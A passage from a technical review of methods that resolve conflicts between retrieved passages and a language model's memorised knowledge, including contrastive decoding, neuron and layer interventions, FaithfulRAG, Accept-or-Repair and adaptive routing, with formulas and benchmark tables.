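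Hiding the words with the largest gradients could easily backfire, because the length of a gradient shows how much a word matters but not which answer it favours. In the Argentina document, "2022" is probably among the words that matter most to the choice between "two" and "three". If a program hid it, the document would list only two wins, and the model would be more likely to answer "two". Multiplying the gradient by the embedding gives a signed score that estimates the direction of the effect. But a word that triggers the memory, such as "Argentina", may also be one the model needs to understand the question.

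In the closest experiment, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (*When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, 2025) showed vision-language models pictures that contradict common sense, such as a wolf howling at the sun, and asked them to complete a sentence like "The wolf is howling at the". With the picture, LLaVA-NeXT 7B gave the common-sense ending in 27% of 436 cases.

To find the parts of each image responsible for this, the researchers then ranked image tokens either by the size of their gradients for the picture's answer or by the attention they received from 20 heads already found to favour that answer. They set the embeddings of the top-ranked tokens to zero. Removing the top 10% to 30% by attention sharply increased the share of common-sense endings, which levelled off at about 80% as more tokens were removed. Removing tokens chosen by gradient had a smaller effect, and removing random tokens changed little.

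In a separate check on 20 images, Ortu and colleagues outlined the object that contradicted common sense. For Gemma 3 12B, attention was typically 4.41 times as strong on the object as on the background, and the gradient was 1.74 times as strong. Attention had an advantage because the researchers had chosen the attention heads for their role in these conflicts. The masking also restored the memorised answer, which is the opposite of what a RAG system needs.

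There appears to be no published method for text RAG that uses gradients to find and mask conflicting words. The closest methods instead increase the influence of the text they find. Basu and colleagues put the sentence their attention head selects into the prompt, and also found that this beat CAD. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) uses a classifier on the model's internal states to mark the knowledge in a passage that conflicts with memory, then trains the model to attend to it more.

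### Strengthening individual neurons

Changing a model's neurons leaves the prompt intact, which avoids one difficulty of masking. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) used integrated gradients in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* to find the neurons in BERT that express particular facts, such as the capital of Ireland. They measured how the probability of the right answer changed as a neuron's activation rose from zero to its normal value. They used several prompts for each fact and kept the neurons that scored highly on most of them, to exclude neurons that respond only to a particular wording.

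The method selected about four neurons per fact. Setting their activations to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31%. Making the same changes to neurons chosen by how active they were had almost no effect, so activity alone was a poor guide to a neuron's influence.

Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *IRCAN*, looked instead for neurons that process the prompt's context. Their baseline is the neuron's value with the question alone, v_0, and the end point is its value with the context added, v_c. P is the probability of the correct answer when the model sees both:

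Attr = (v_c − v_0) · ∫₀¹ P′(v_0 + s(v_c − v_0)) ds

Because only one neuron changes, this integral equals P(v_c) − P(v_0). A score of 0.03 means that returning the neuron to its question-only value would lower the probability of the correct answer by 3 percentage points. A high score shows that the neuron causally affects this probability, but only for that prompt and that replacement value. It doesn't predict the effect of making the neuron several times stronger than normal.

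For each example, IRCAN collects the 20 neurons with the highest scores. It then picks the 1 to 16 neurons that occur most often across examples and multiplies their weights by a factor between 2 and 20. Scoring needs the correct answers, so this search has to happen before the model is used, and the same neurons then stay strengthened for every question. The researchers chose the number of neurons and the factor on half of each dataset and tested on the other half. The table gives accuracy on MemoTrap in per cent.

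| Model | Ordinary decoding | CAD | IRCAN | IRCAN and CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 23.2 | 24.5 | 24.7 | 27.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 24.5 | 44.6 | 56.1 | 61.8 |
| Amber 7B | 25.0 | 36.1 | 41.2 | 45.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 20.3 | 39.7 | 47.8 | 54.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 27.1 | 39.2 | 52.2 | 58.6 |

Strengthening or switching off the same number of random neurons left accuracy close to the original model's, so the search found neurons that matter for this task. IRCAN's benefit was less consistent on two multiple-choice tests in which ChatGPT had written an explanation supporting a wrong answer. It beat CAD in three of eight comparisons. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, IRCAN raised accuracy on one of these tests from 39.9% to 42.7%, while CAD reached 52.9%.

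IRCAN also lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 50.7% to 36.9% for Llama 3 8B and from 23.1% to 12.4% for Llama 2 13B. The neurons that help a model follow an odd instruction evidently affect other abilities too. Shi, Jin and colleagues nevertheless conclude that IRCAN rarely affects general ability, since the average over six tests never fell by more than 2.8 points. They did not test IRCAN on retrieved documents.

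### Switching off feed-forward layers

*ParamMute* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses activations, not gradients, to choose whole feed-forward layers to suppress. It measures the share of neurons in each layer with a positive value, averaged over the tokens of an answer, and compares answers that contradict the retrieved evidence with answers that match it. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, the contradicting answers had more active neurons in some middle and late layers. The method sets the output of a layer to zero if it is among the eight with the largest gap.

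The gap is weaker evidence about memory than it looks, because both groups contain only answers the model gave consistently without a passage. The comparison therefore shows how memorised answers that conflict with the evidence differ from those that agree with it, not how answers from memory differ from answers based on a passage.

In a causal test, switching off the chosen layers made the contradicting answers less likely. But switching off a quarter of a model's feed-forward layers could make almost any answer less likely, and the test covered only the contradicting ones.

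Suppressing the layers needs labelled examples but no training. ParamMute's second stage fine-tunes the suppressed model to give the right answer from the passage, and to make that answer more likely, by a set margin, with the passage than without it. The table separates the two stages and shows how well answers matched the passage and the memorised answer, averaged over six question sets in which a reliable passage contradicted the model's memory.

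| Version of Llama 3 8B Instruct | Match with passage | Match with memory |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 63.4 | 10.9 |
| Suppression only | 68.6 | 6.3 |
| Training only | 69.5 | 7.0 |
| Both stages (ParamMute) | 69.5 | 6.2 |
| ParamMute with random layers | 67.7 | 7.2 |
| ParamMute with the bottom layers | 62.3 | 7.2 |

Suppression alone raised matches with the passage's answer by about 5 points, which supports the idea that these layers push the model towards its memory. Once the model had been trained, suppression added almost nothing on that measure and reduced matches with memory by 0.8 points. Suppressing random layers came within 2 points of suppressing the selected ones, so the choice of layers mattered less than the theory predicts. Suppressing ten or more layers caused a sharp drop in matches with the passage, so these layers do more than store facts.

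On the single-fact part of ConFiQA, the full ParamMute method raised the share of answers matching the passage from 26.2% to 81.2%. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 78.0%, and fine-tuning with counterfactual passages reached 82.0%. These results can't show how well ParamMute would work during generation without retraining.

### Finding the suppressing layers for each question

A fixed set of layers can't adapt to each question, so in *CoRect* (February 2026), Ma, Zhang and Nie choose the layers again at every token. They build on the logit lens, which FIDES also uses to convert a layer's vector into token probabilities. They applied it to 500 conflict questions from Natural Questions that the model had answered wrongly. In 282 of them, the correct answer ranked first at some layer but not at the end. It lost first place in the intermediate layers in 154 cases and at the last layer in 128.

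Ma and colleagues call this parametric suppression and attribute it to feed-forward layers overwriting what attention had taken from the passage with memorised facts. The count alone doesn't prove that explanation, because a wrong answer might also rank first at some layer and then drop. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that some of these changes may be part of normal reasoning.

CoRect doesn't need to know the correct answer. At each step it

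- runs the model on the full prompt and on the instruction alone, and measures how much more likely each token is under the full prompt, averaged over the last few layers
- takes the tokens with the largest increases and adds to each one's score the attention that the last layer pays to it in the passage
- treats the top token as the target, and finds the feed-forward layers whose output u lowers the target's logit
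- cancels that part of their output

With w as the target's row in the matrix that turns vectors into logits, the correction added to each of these layers is

φ = −α · (u·w / ‖w‖²) · w

Here α sets the strength of the correction. If a layer contributes −1.5 to the target's logit, α = 1 changes that contribution to 0 and α = 2 changes it to +1.5. In the Argentina example, where the logits were 5 for "two" and 4 for "three", correcting one such layer with α = 1 would raise "three" to about 5.5 and change the answer. This estimate ignores how later layers respond to the change.

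CoRect's weak point is its choice of target. The instruction alone gives no hint about Argentina, so the full prompt raises the probability of the memorised answer as well as the passage's. Suppose "Two" and "Three" each have a probability of 0.01 under the instruction alone, and 0.50 and 0.40 under the full prompt. "Two" then has the larger increase, and only the attention score can put "Three" ahead. If the passage only lists the years, that score doesn't help, just as context-fidelity boosting doesn't, and CoRect would choose "Two" and strengthen the memorised answer.

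Ma and colleagues tested four models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. The table gives exact match in per cent, averaged over the models. The five other sets have no artificial conflicts.

| Decoding | NQ-Swap | Five other sets |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 56.3 | 53.9 |
| CAD | 74.9 | 56.1 |
| COIECD | 61.6 | 55.7 |
| AdaCAD | 65.5 | 54.3 |
| CoRect | 76.6 | 60.9 |

CoRect was barely better than CAD on NQ-Swap, and its main advantage was on questions without artificial conflicts. CAD also gained accuracy on those questions, but it lost accuracy on a similar group in Wang and colleagues' tests. The two sets of tests therefore probably used different prompts or contrast strengths, which makes CoRect's lead hard to compare across papers.

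Two further checks support CoRect's method. Correcting the layers worked better than writing the target token directly, which in one case produced "Ciff Richard" instead of "Cliff Richard". CoRect also selected over 70% of the layers that a causal test identified. In that test, the researchers restored each layer's normal output in a disrupted run and looked for layers that lowered the right answer's probability.

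### Whether a high score marks a cause

All these methods assume that a part with a high score is a good place to intervene. In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested the related assumption that a signal predicting whether a model will follow its passage also gives a good way to change whether it does. They gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct pairs of passages that differed only in the answer, one matching the model's memorised answer and one contradicting it, and compared the hidden states (the network's internal vectors) at the end of the prompt.

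The distance between the two states predicted the model's choice well, with an AUROC of 0.960 on 112 questions from NQ-Swap. A signed measure of how far the state had moved along the first principal component, the direction in which such differences vary most, did much worse, with an AUROC of 0.593.

The ranking reversed when the researchers tried to change the answer. On 110 questions where the model had followed its memory over the passage, they shifted its hidden states by the same amount in each of several directions. One direction came from the average gradient of the logit difference between the passage's answer and the memorised answer. The table also shows how often the model still answered correctly when the passage agreed with its memory.

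| Direction of the shift | Answers changed to the passage's | Accuracy with agreeing passages |
|---|---|---|
| First principal component | 24 of 110 | 97.8% |
| Distance, with a sign added | 18 of 110 | 78.4% |
| Average gradient | 12 of 110 | 90.2% |
| Distance, without a sign | 0 of 110 | 70.1% |
| Random | 0 of 110 | 97.1% |

The zero for the unsigned distance is unsurprising, because a distance doesn't show which way to move. The gradient result matters more for the methods in this section. The gradient changed half as many answers as the principal component and did more damage when nothing needed correcting.

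The gradient worked better in later layers than in earlier ones. On a separate set of NQ-Swap questions, it moved the model's preference by 0.14 in the middle third of the layers and 0.39 in the last third, while the principal component moved it by 0.39 and 0.43. A gradient describes the effect of a small change, so it is probably a better guide when few layers remain between the change and the output.

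Yu and colleagues did not test MIRAGE, IRCAN, ParamMute or CoRect. They also averaged their gradient over training questions, while CoRect chooses a new target at every step and IRCAN measures each neuron's effect directly. The study therefore shows that scores need testing by intervention, as IRCAN does by comparing its neurons with random ones, but it does not show that any of these four methods picks the wrong parts.

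Some of its figures also need checking. For Llama, the share of questions that moved as intended is 87.5% in all 24 comparisons between the principal component and other directions, although the average advantage ranges from 0.007 to 0.414. Effects that differ this much would rarely produce the same share every time.

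## The case that tokens are the wrong unit

The methods described so far all intervene in the choice of the next token, by changing probabilities, attention heads or neurons. But conflicts between a passage and the model's memory are about facts, and one fact can span several tokens and be worded in several ways. Some researchers therefore argue that token scores are the wrong place to detect or resolve a conflict. Zhou and colleagues, for example, use a classifier that predicts conflict for whole sentences, because in their view COIECD and AdaCAD disturb token probabilities in unintended ways and model conflict too simply.

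### Answers that run on or stop early

An answer ends when the model chooses a special end token, and contrastive decoding rescales that token's score like any other. Let w be a word that could continue the answer and s the end token. In CAD's formula, the log-odds of continuing are

log [ p̃(w) / p̃(s) ] = L_c + α·(L_c − L_0)

where L_c = log [p_c(w)/p_c(s)] is the log-odds of continuing with the passage and L_0 is the same quantity without it. If the passage raises the odds of continuing, CAD raises them further. If the passage lowers them, CAD lowers them further. Jiang and colleagues, who derived this result, point out that the effect has no limit as α grows. When L_c and L_c − L_0 have opposite signs, the decision flips once α exceeds −L_c / (L_c − L_0).

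Two invented cases show both outcomes with α = 1.

| Answer so far | Next token | Without the passage | With the passage | CAD score | CAD probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenland | shark | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 36% |
| | End | 0.001 | 0.04 | 1.60 | 63% |
| | Other | 0.019 | 0.01 | 0.01 | under 1% |
| Sudan | End | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 30% |
| | has | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 68% |
| | Other | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 3% |

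In the first case, ordinary decoding writes "Greenland shark", but CAD stops after "Greenland" once α reaches about 0.85. After "Greenland", the model's memory alone makes "shark" almost certain, so the passage can't raise its probability much, while the end token's probability rises forty-fold from a tiny base. In the second case, CAD continues an answer that was already complete once α reaches about 0.55.

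Jiang and colleagues observed both errors with α = 1. Qwen2.5 7B shortened "Greenland shark" to "Greenland" and "Alexander Fleming" to "Alexander". When asked which country has the most pyramids, Llama 3 8B wrote "Sudan" and then copied the rest of a sentence from the passage. Mistral 7B failed in a third way, producing rows of underscores, copyright notices from a website, or only the heading "Instructions:".

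The formula also explains this collapse into filler. Suppose an underscore has a probability of one in ten million without the passage and one in a thousand with it. Its CAD score is (10⁻³)² / 10⁻⁷ = 10, whereas an answer with a probability of 0.8 without the passage can score at most 1.25. Discarding very unlikely tokens before applying the contrast could prevent this, but it would not help with early stopping or running on, where stopping and continuing are both plausible.

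Jiang and colleagues suggest instead that the early stops occur because Qwen's memory favours end tokens and the negative exponent on the prior distribution amplifies this preference. But a negative exponent penalises the tokens that the prior distribution favours. In their formula, the end token gains probability only if the passage makes stopping relatively more likely.

The table gives scores for the three models on 400 questions each. The models could answer these questions from memory, and the passages contained the same correct answers.

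| Model | Typical error | Exact match, ordinary → CAD | Token F1, ordinary → CAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Runs on | 64.8 → 21.3 | 73.9 → 37.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Stops early | 86.0 → 36.3 | 90.8 → 56.2 |
| Mistral 7B | Filler | 82.8 → 25.0 | 87.8 → 27.5 |

Qwen's F1 stays well above its exact match because a shortened answer still shares words with the right one. Mistral's two scores are almost equal under CAD, so its wrong outputs shared almost no words with the right answers.

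These were base models, without instruction training. The effect was much smaller in the six instruction-trained models that Lee, Park and Lim told to reply in a few words. On ordinary passages, CAD lengthened the average answer by 0.4 tokens in five of them and shortened Mistral 7B's by 0.5. The prompt without the passage also included the request for a short answer, which probably kept the odds of stopping similar with and without the passage.

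### Answers that pick the wrong item from the passage

Llama 3.1 8B answered "Zooey Rice" instead of "Rashida Jones". Its answer came entirely from the passage, but it named the character, not the actor. CAD has no separate record of who plays whom to check the answer against.

Lee and colleagues found the same kind of error in Qwen3 8B. They asked it how many games in a row the University of Connecticut's women's basketball team had won. According to the passage, the team held the two longest winning streaks, the longest of 111 games. The model answered "111" with ordinary sampling and "two" with CAD.

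CAD can also lead a model away from the passage. On ordinary passages, it changed 18.5% of the sampled answers that appeared in the passage, and 41% of the replacements did not appear there. CAD turned 12.2% of the correct answers into errors, while drawing a second sample without CAD did so for 2.7%, so random variation explains only a small part of these errors.

Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulRAG*, measured this trade-off on versions of SQuAD and MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions, with entities in the passages swapped to create conflicts. They sorted wrong answers into three groups: those that were the same with and without the passage, those that changed to something else the passage mentioned, and all other errors. The table gives each group's share of all answers from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, averaged over the two datasets.

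| Method | Unchanged from memory | Wrong item from the passage | Other errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 15.0 | 6.2 | 10.2 | 31.3 |
| CAD | 9.8 | 11.7 | 6.7 | 28.1 |
| COIECD | 6.5 | 19.0 | 9.2 | 34.6 |
| FaithfulRAG | 8.2 | 4.6 | 5.7 | 18.5 |

CAD reduced errors caused by answering from memory by about five points, but errors in which the model chose the wrong item rose by about as much. The COIECD row is less certain because the accuracy scores in the same paper imply a total error of about 29%, not 34.6%.

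### Paraphrase, aliases, negation and chains of facts

Different names for the same thing can look like a conflict. Suppose a model gives "Holland" a probability of 0.8 and "Netherlands" 0.1 without the passage, and the reverse with it. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is then 0.45, three times as high as in the earlier contradiction example, although the two answers mean the same thing. AdaCAD would apply as much contrast here as it typically does at its peak on NQ-Swap. In this example the contrast only favours the passage's wording, but it could also disturb the surrounding tokens.

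The comparison also assumes that one question reveals what the model has memorised. Fouilhé and colleagues, describing earlier work, note that a model can give different answers when a question is rephrased, but the prior distribution reflects only one phrasing. In their test, Jiang and colleagues asked about each fact in three ways and dropped facts on which the model was inconsistent, but a decoder in use has only the user's question.

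Negation is hardest for methods that reward words from the passage. If a document states that Lagos is no longer the capital of Nigeria, context-fidelity boosting would make "Lagos" more likely. CAD would amplify the sentence's effect on the model's predictions, so it would help only if the sentence had made "Lagos" less likely. None of the tests described so far isolates negation, so how often this happens is unknown.

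Direct evidence on facts spread over several sentences partly contradicts the objection. Lee, Park and Lim tested six models on ConFiQA. With ordinary sampling, the models averaged an F1 of 71.6 on single facts, 61.9 on chains with one altered fact and 55.9 on chains with several. CAD added 4.0, 3.7 and 2.7 points respectively, so its benefit shrank as the reasoning became longer. FCD, their method with separate contrasts for the instruction and the passage, added 6.5, 6.6 and 8.3 points. Contrasting tokens can therefore help a model combine facts, even though no single token represents the whole chain.

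### FaithfulRAG: reasoning about facts in words

FaithfulRAG avoids token scores by having the model write down what it knows. It first uses three prompts, none of which contains the passage:

1. The model lists the knowledge needed to answer the question.
2. It writes a background document of about 100 words from that list.
3. It extracts short factual statements from the document.

A program then cuts the retrieved passage into small chunks. A separate embedding model turns the chunks and the statements into vectors, and the program keeps the five chunks most similar to the statements. The final prompt contains these chunks under the heading "Facts", followed by the full passage under "Context". The model's instructions are to answer from the facts, to consult the context if the facts are insufficient, and to give its reasoning before its answer.

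One test question asks what is likely to happen when a meteorite impact makes a planet spin faster. In reality its days become shorter, but the passage describes an invented planet whose gravity grew stronger. Llama 3.1 8B wrote statements about the conservation of angular momentum. The program used these statements to find chunks about rotation and gravity, and the model then gave the passage's answer, that gravity would become stronger.

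The first stages work more like a second search inside the passage, with the model's memory as the query, than like the identification of conflicting facts that Zhang and colleagues describe. The chunks labelled "Facts" come from the passage, and the final prompt doesn't include the model's own statements. Similarity also measures shared subject matter, so a chunk that contradicts a statement can match it as closely as one that confirms it.

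The gains were still large. The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. RealtimeQA contains questions about the news, and some of the passages supplied with them are irrelevant.

| Method | FaithEval | RealtimeQA | MuSiQue, altered | SQuAD, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 63.3 | 67.3 | 67.8 | 69.5 |
| CAD | 66.2 | 61.9 | 72.6 | 71.2 |
| FaithfulRAG | 79.8 | 81.4 | 79.9 | 86.3 |

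With the unaltered passages, FaithfulRAG scored 1.3 points above ordinary decoding on MuSiQue and 1.4 above it on SQuAD, while CAD lost accuracy on both. However, the paper gives two scoring rules. In the main text, a response is correct if it contains the right answer, but in the appendix it must match the answer exactly. If the scoring also covered the written reasoning, the main-text rule would favour a method that produces more text.

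The ablations suggest that the gain comes mainly from the final prompt. The full method averaged 81.9% accuracy over the four sets. Skipping the list of required knowledge lowered this by 1.1 points, and skipping the background document lowered it by 1.9. Replacing the final prompt with a simple one that placed the selected chunks before the passage lowered it by 22.2 points, to below the model's accuracy with the passage alone. Zhang and colleagues did not try selecting chunks by their similarity to the question, which would have shown whether the model's own statements matter.

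### Accept-or-Repair: checking the finished answer

Accept-or-Repair, which Lee and colleagues published in October 2026, leaves most answers alone. It waits until the model has finished an answer and then checks it against the passage:

1. Sample an answer a from the normal prompt. If the passage supports it, return it.
2. Otherwise, sample an answer m from the question without the passage.
3. Generate a first repair with CAD. Return it if the passage supports it and the memory veto allows it.
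4. If not, generate a second repair with instructive decoding, which subtracts the prediction under an instruction to ignore the passage, and apply the same checks.
5. If neither passes, return the first repair that states an answer and that the veto allows. If there is none, return a.

For a short answer, the support test is a string match. The program converts the answer and the passage to lower case, removes articles and basic punctuation, and checks whether the answer appears in the passage as an unbroken run of whole words. The answers "yes" and "no" always pass. For a multiple-choice question, the passage must contain the text of the chosen option and of no other option.

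The memory veto blocks a return to the memorised answer, m. On open questions, if the passage doesn't contain m, step 5 can't return a repair that repeats m. On multiple-choice questions, the program scores each option by how much of its wording appears in the passage. If another option scores higher than m, the decoder can't choose m's letter during the repairs.

In one altered passage, an actor called Neal Dahlen voices Hiccup in *How to Train Your Dragon 2*. Llama 3.1 8B first answered "Jay Baruchel", the real actor, and CAD gave the same answer. That name wasn't in the passage, so the method moved on to the second repair, which gave "Neal Dahlen".

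The method can handle the Argentina example even if the document lists the winning years without the word "three". Both "two" and "three" then fail the support test. If m is "two" and CAD produces "three", the veto excludes "two" and step 5 can return "three". But if the document also mentions, say, two lost finals, the wrong answer "two" passes the support test at step 1.

### What Accept-or-Repair gained

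Across six models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, the average score rose by 12.5 points over ordinary sampling on counterfactual passages, from 60.3 to 72.8. On ordinary passages it rose by 2.3 points, from 74.7 to 77.0. Lee and colleagues explain the second gain by splitting a decoder's effect into two parts:

change in score = P(S)·Δ_S + P(not S)·Δ_(not S)

S is the event that the passage supports the first answer, and each Δ is the average change the decoder makes in the corresponding case. For CAD on ordinary passages, the two terms were −3.4 and +1.3 points. Keeping every supported answer makes the first term zero. Accept-or-Repair turned four of the 24,639 correct first answers on ordinary passages into wrong ones. In all four, the passage contained the answer only inside a longer word, such as "Ghana" in "Ghanaian".

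The table shows how much the average score changed when Lee and colleagues altered one part of the method.

| Change to the method | Counterfactual passages | Ordinary passages |
|---|---|---|
| Repair every answer, supported or not | +0.7 | −1.3 |
| Remove the memory veto | −3.2 | 0.0 |
| Use only the CAD repair | −1.6 | −1.0 |
| Use only the instructive repair | −2.4 | −0.3 |
| Replace both repairs with new ordinary samples | −6.1 | −1.6 |
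| Replace both repairs with samples from a stricter prompt | −4.9 | −1.2 |
| Take a majority vote of three ordinary answers | −12.4 | −2.1 |
| Add a third repair limited to wording from the passage | +1.4 | +0.9 |

In the first row, the method repaired every answer but still checked the repairs against the passage. It scored 75.7 on ordinary passages, one point above sampling, so keeping supported answers is not the only safeguard.

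The 12.5-point gain combines results from two quite different tests: 8.3 points on NQ-Swap, which uses open questions, and 16.8 on FaithEval, which uses multiple-choice questions. On FaithEval, adding the veto to ordinary sampling raised accuracy from 63.6% to 74.5%, about two-thirds of the full gain. Choosing the option that shared the most wording with the passage, without using a language model, scored 61.4%, so part of the success on FaithEval reflects word overlap.

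Judging answers by meaning also reduces the gain on ordinary passages. With Qwen2.5 32B judging answers to open questions, Accept-or-Repair gained 3.9 points on NQ-Swap and 0.3 on ordinary passages. With Gemma 4 31B as the judge, it gained 7.1 points on NQ-Swap and, going by the reported average, lost about 0.3 on ordinary passages. The Qwen judge is less reliable, since it rejected 35% of the NQ-Swap answers that matched the reference exactly. On ordinary passages, the method therefore seems to preserve correct answers more than it adds new ones.

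### The reply from the token-level side

Accept-or-Repair works on whole answers, but it still relies on contrastive decoding to produce better ones. On NQ-Swap, its gain over sampling was 8.3 points with contrastive repairs, 4.2 with samples from a stricter prompt and 1.2 with ordinary resampling. Lee and colleagues also tried telling the model that its answer did not occur in the passage and asking again. The model repeated 45% of the rejected answers, and the passage supported only 15% of its new answers, compared with 33% of CAD's answers to the same questions.

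Another weakness of the objection is that token probabilities can reflect a paraphrase, a negation or a chain of facts if the model has understood it, because the model computes them after reading the whole passage. This may be why FCD's gains didn't shrink on the longer chains in ConFiQA.

The string match is less sensitive to meaning than the methods it is supposed to correct. It would have accepted "Zooey Rice" or "two" as a first answer, because each appears in its passage. Accept-or-Repair avoids these errors only when ordinary sampling gets the answer right. About 85% of the answers that the string match accepted on ordinary passages had an F1 of at least 0.5.

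NQ-Swap also suits the test unusually well, because its altered passages usually don't contain the memorised answer. The test flagged 99.5% of the first answers that repeated the original answer, compared with 54% to 55% for three alternatives: the answer's probability, the model's own judgement of whether the passage supported it, and a separate model trained to judge whether one text supports another. But real documents often mention an outdated fact alongside the new one. In the ordinary question sets, 6.6% to 20.5% of passages contained a wrong answer that the model gave from memory.

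The test is harder to apply to longer answers. For one-sentence answers, Lee and colleagues ignored function words and words that appeared in the question, then required every other word to occur somewhere in the passage. With this version, the method gained 8.4 points on NQ-Swap and 0.7 on ordinary passages. But the rule ignores word order, so a sentence that reverses who defeated whom would pass. Essays and summaries need a test that recognises paraphrase and combines facts from different sentences. The two alternatives that come closest to judging meaning, the model's own assessment and the separate support model, were worse than the string match at choosing which short answers to repair.

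## The case against always favouring the passage

Suppose the passage in the invented contradiction case is false and "Two" is the right answer. Ordinary decoding would still give "Two", but CAD and AdaCAD would both switch to "Three". The same contrast that corrects an outdated memory would here copy the passage's error into the answer. Each distribution is the same whether the passage or the memory is wrong, so the distributions can't be used to distinguish the two cases.

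Retrieved text can be wrong because it is outdated, off-topic, or deliberately planted. Jiang and colleagues therefore object to the assumption in CAD and its successors that the passage is always the better source.

There is a good case for favouring the passage when someone has vetted the documents. A hospital that retrieves its own dosing protocol, or a firm that retrieves its own contracts, wants the answer in the document. If the document is wrong, its owner can correct it, but an answer that departs from it without saying so hides the error. Memorised knowledge is also of little use for private facts. In a test of 568 invented company facts, described below, three models answered none correctly without documents. Lee, Park and Lim also treat following the passage as the goal. Yuan and colleagues took a middle position, basing COIECD's rule for non-conflicting tokens on the prior distribution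 because a passage may not fully answer the question, although the prior cancels out at their setting of α = 1.

### One scale for the earlier methods

Jiang and colleagues showed that most of these methods are members of one power family:

q_τ(y) ∝ p_0(y)^(1−τ) · p_c(y)^τ

The parameter τ sets how much weight the passage gets. At τ = 0 the model answers from memory, and at τ = 1 it decodes normally with the passage. Between 0 and 1, the log-odds of any two tokens lie between their values with and without the passage. Above 1, the memory distribution gets a negative exponent, which pushes the log-odds past their values with the passage and further from those without it.

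Each half of the scale solves a different optimisation problem. Interpolation gives the distribution closest to the prior, in KL divergence, among all those within a set distance of the contextual distribution. Extrapolation minimises

KL(q ‖ p_c) − η · KL(q ‖ p_0), with τ = 1/(1 − η)

so it rewards distance from memory. CAD with α = 1 has τ = 2 and therefore η = ½.

| Method | τ |
|---|---|
| CAD | 1 + α |
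| AdaCAD | 1 + the Jensen–Shannon divergence, so 1 to 2 |
| COIECD, α = 1 | 1 for non-conflicting tokens, 2 for conflicting ones |
| CoCoA, published formula | 0 to 1 |
| CoCoA, released code | 1.5 |
| ECD | 0 to 1 |

The two rows for CoCoA show why its published formula could not produce its published results. According to Jiang and colleagues, the code fixes the weight w at 0.5 and then adds the whole difference between the two log-distributions, which makes it an extrapolating method. FCD and Zhao and colleagues' rule are outside the family because they use a third prediction.

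### The reversal threshold

Let ℓ_0 be the log-odds of token a against token b without the passage, and ℓ_c the log-odds with it. In the power family, the log-odds change in a straight line as τ grows:

ℓ(τ) = (1 − τ)·ℓ_0 + τ·ℓ_c

The preference therefore reverses at a single point, the reversal threshold:

τ* = ℓ_0 / (ℓ_0 − ℓ_c)

Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.90 and "Lyon" 0.01 as the capital of France, and a false passage changes these to 0.10 and 0.85. Then ℓ_0 is 4.50, ℓ_c is −2.14 and τ* is 0.68, so the model answers "Paris" when τ is below 0.68 and "Lyon" when it is above. Jiang and colleagues tested four models on this question. All four answered "Paris" without a passage but "Lyon" when given a passage naming Lyon, both under ordinary decoding and under all four earlier contrastive methods.

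If the same probabilities came from a true passage correcting a false memory, the threshold would still be 0.68, but only a τ above it would give the right answer. Jiang and colleagues call it correction when only the passage is right, resistance when only the memory is right, and agreement when both are. Correction needs a τ above the threshold and resistance needs one below it, so no fixed τ works for both.

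Their formal definition of correction requires the contextual distribution to prefer the right token already, so ordinary decoding succeeds without extrapolation. CAD was designed for cases where the passage only narrows the gap. The threshold is 1.5 in the Argentina example and about 1.09 in the contradiction case. The argument for extrapolation depends on how common such near misses are.

### TriState-Bench

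Jiang and colleagues built a test, TriState-Bench, that measures the three cases separately for each model. They started with 6,471 facts about people, places and scientific terms, each with three wordings of a question, a correct passage, and a false passage in which another name replaces the answer. The model first answers all three wordings without a passage. A fact counts as known if every answer is right and as wrongly remembered if every answer is wrong. The researchers dropped facts with mixed results. Known facts with false passages test resistance, known facts with correct passages test agreement, and wrongly remembered facts with correct passages test correction. Each case has 400 questions.

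The table shows exact match in per cent for Mistral 7B as τ rises.

| τ | Correction | Resistance | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no passage) | 0.0 | 71.8 | 71.8 |
| 0.25 | 2.3 | 45.0 | 75.5 |
| 0.5 | 20.5 | 28.5 | 79.8 |
| 0.75 | 66.0 | 15.8 | 80.8 |
| 1 (ordinary decoding) | 91.3 | 5.3 | 82.8 |
| 1.25 (CAD, α = 0.25) | 90.8 | 1.8 | 83.8 |
| 1.5 (CAD, α = 0.5) | 87.0 | 0.8 | 73.3 |
| 2 (CAD, α = 1) | 70.5 | 0.3 | 25.0 |

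Most of the loss in resistance happens between τ = 0 and τ = 1, before any contrast is applied. Ordinary decoding with a false passage scored 5.3% or less on all four base models, and the contrastive methods scored slightly lower, at 3.25% or less.

CAD also failed to improve correction, scoring below ordinary decoding on all four models at every α from 0.25 to 1. Near misses were evidently too rare on these passages to outweigh the answers that CAD cut short or made too long. CAD's gains on NQ-Swap were large, which suggests that the benefit of extrapolation depends on how poorly a model follows the passages in a given test.

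### Adaptive Regime Routing

Since no fixed τ works, Jiang and colleagues choose τ at every token. Their method, Adaptive Regime Routing (ARR), compares the highest probability in each distribution:

- If the contextual distribution has the higher peak, τ = 1 + s.
- Otherwise, τ = 1 − s.

Here s is the divergence AdaCAD uses, so ARR amounts to AdaCAD with a gate that can reverse the direction of the correction.

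The gate favours the more concentrated prediction, whether or not it is correct. In the contradiction case, memory peaks at 0.80 and the contextual distribution at 0.50, so the gate shifts towards memory, with s = 0.14 and τ = 0.86. The probability of "Two" rises from 50% to 57%, which is right if the document is false and wrong if it is true. In the example with Paris and Lyon, memory peaks at 0.90 and the passage's answer at 0.85. The divergence is 0.66, so τ falls to 0.34 and the answer returns to "Paris". If the passage had raised "Lyon" to 0.92, the gate would have shifted towards the passage and strengthened the error.

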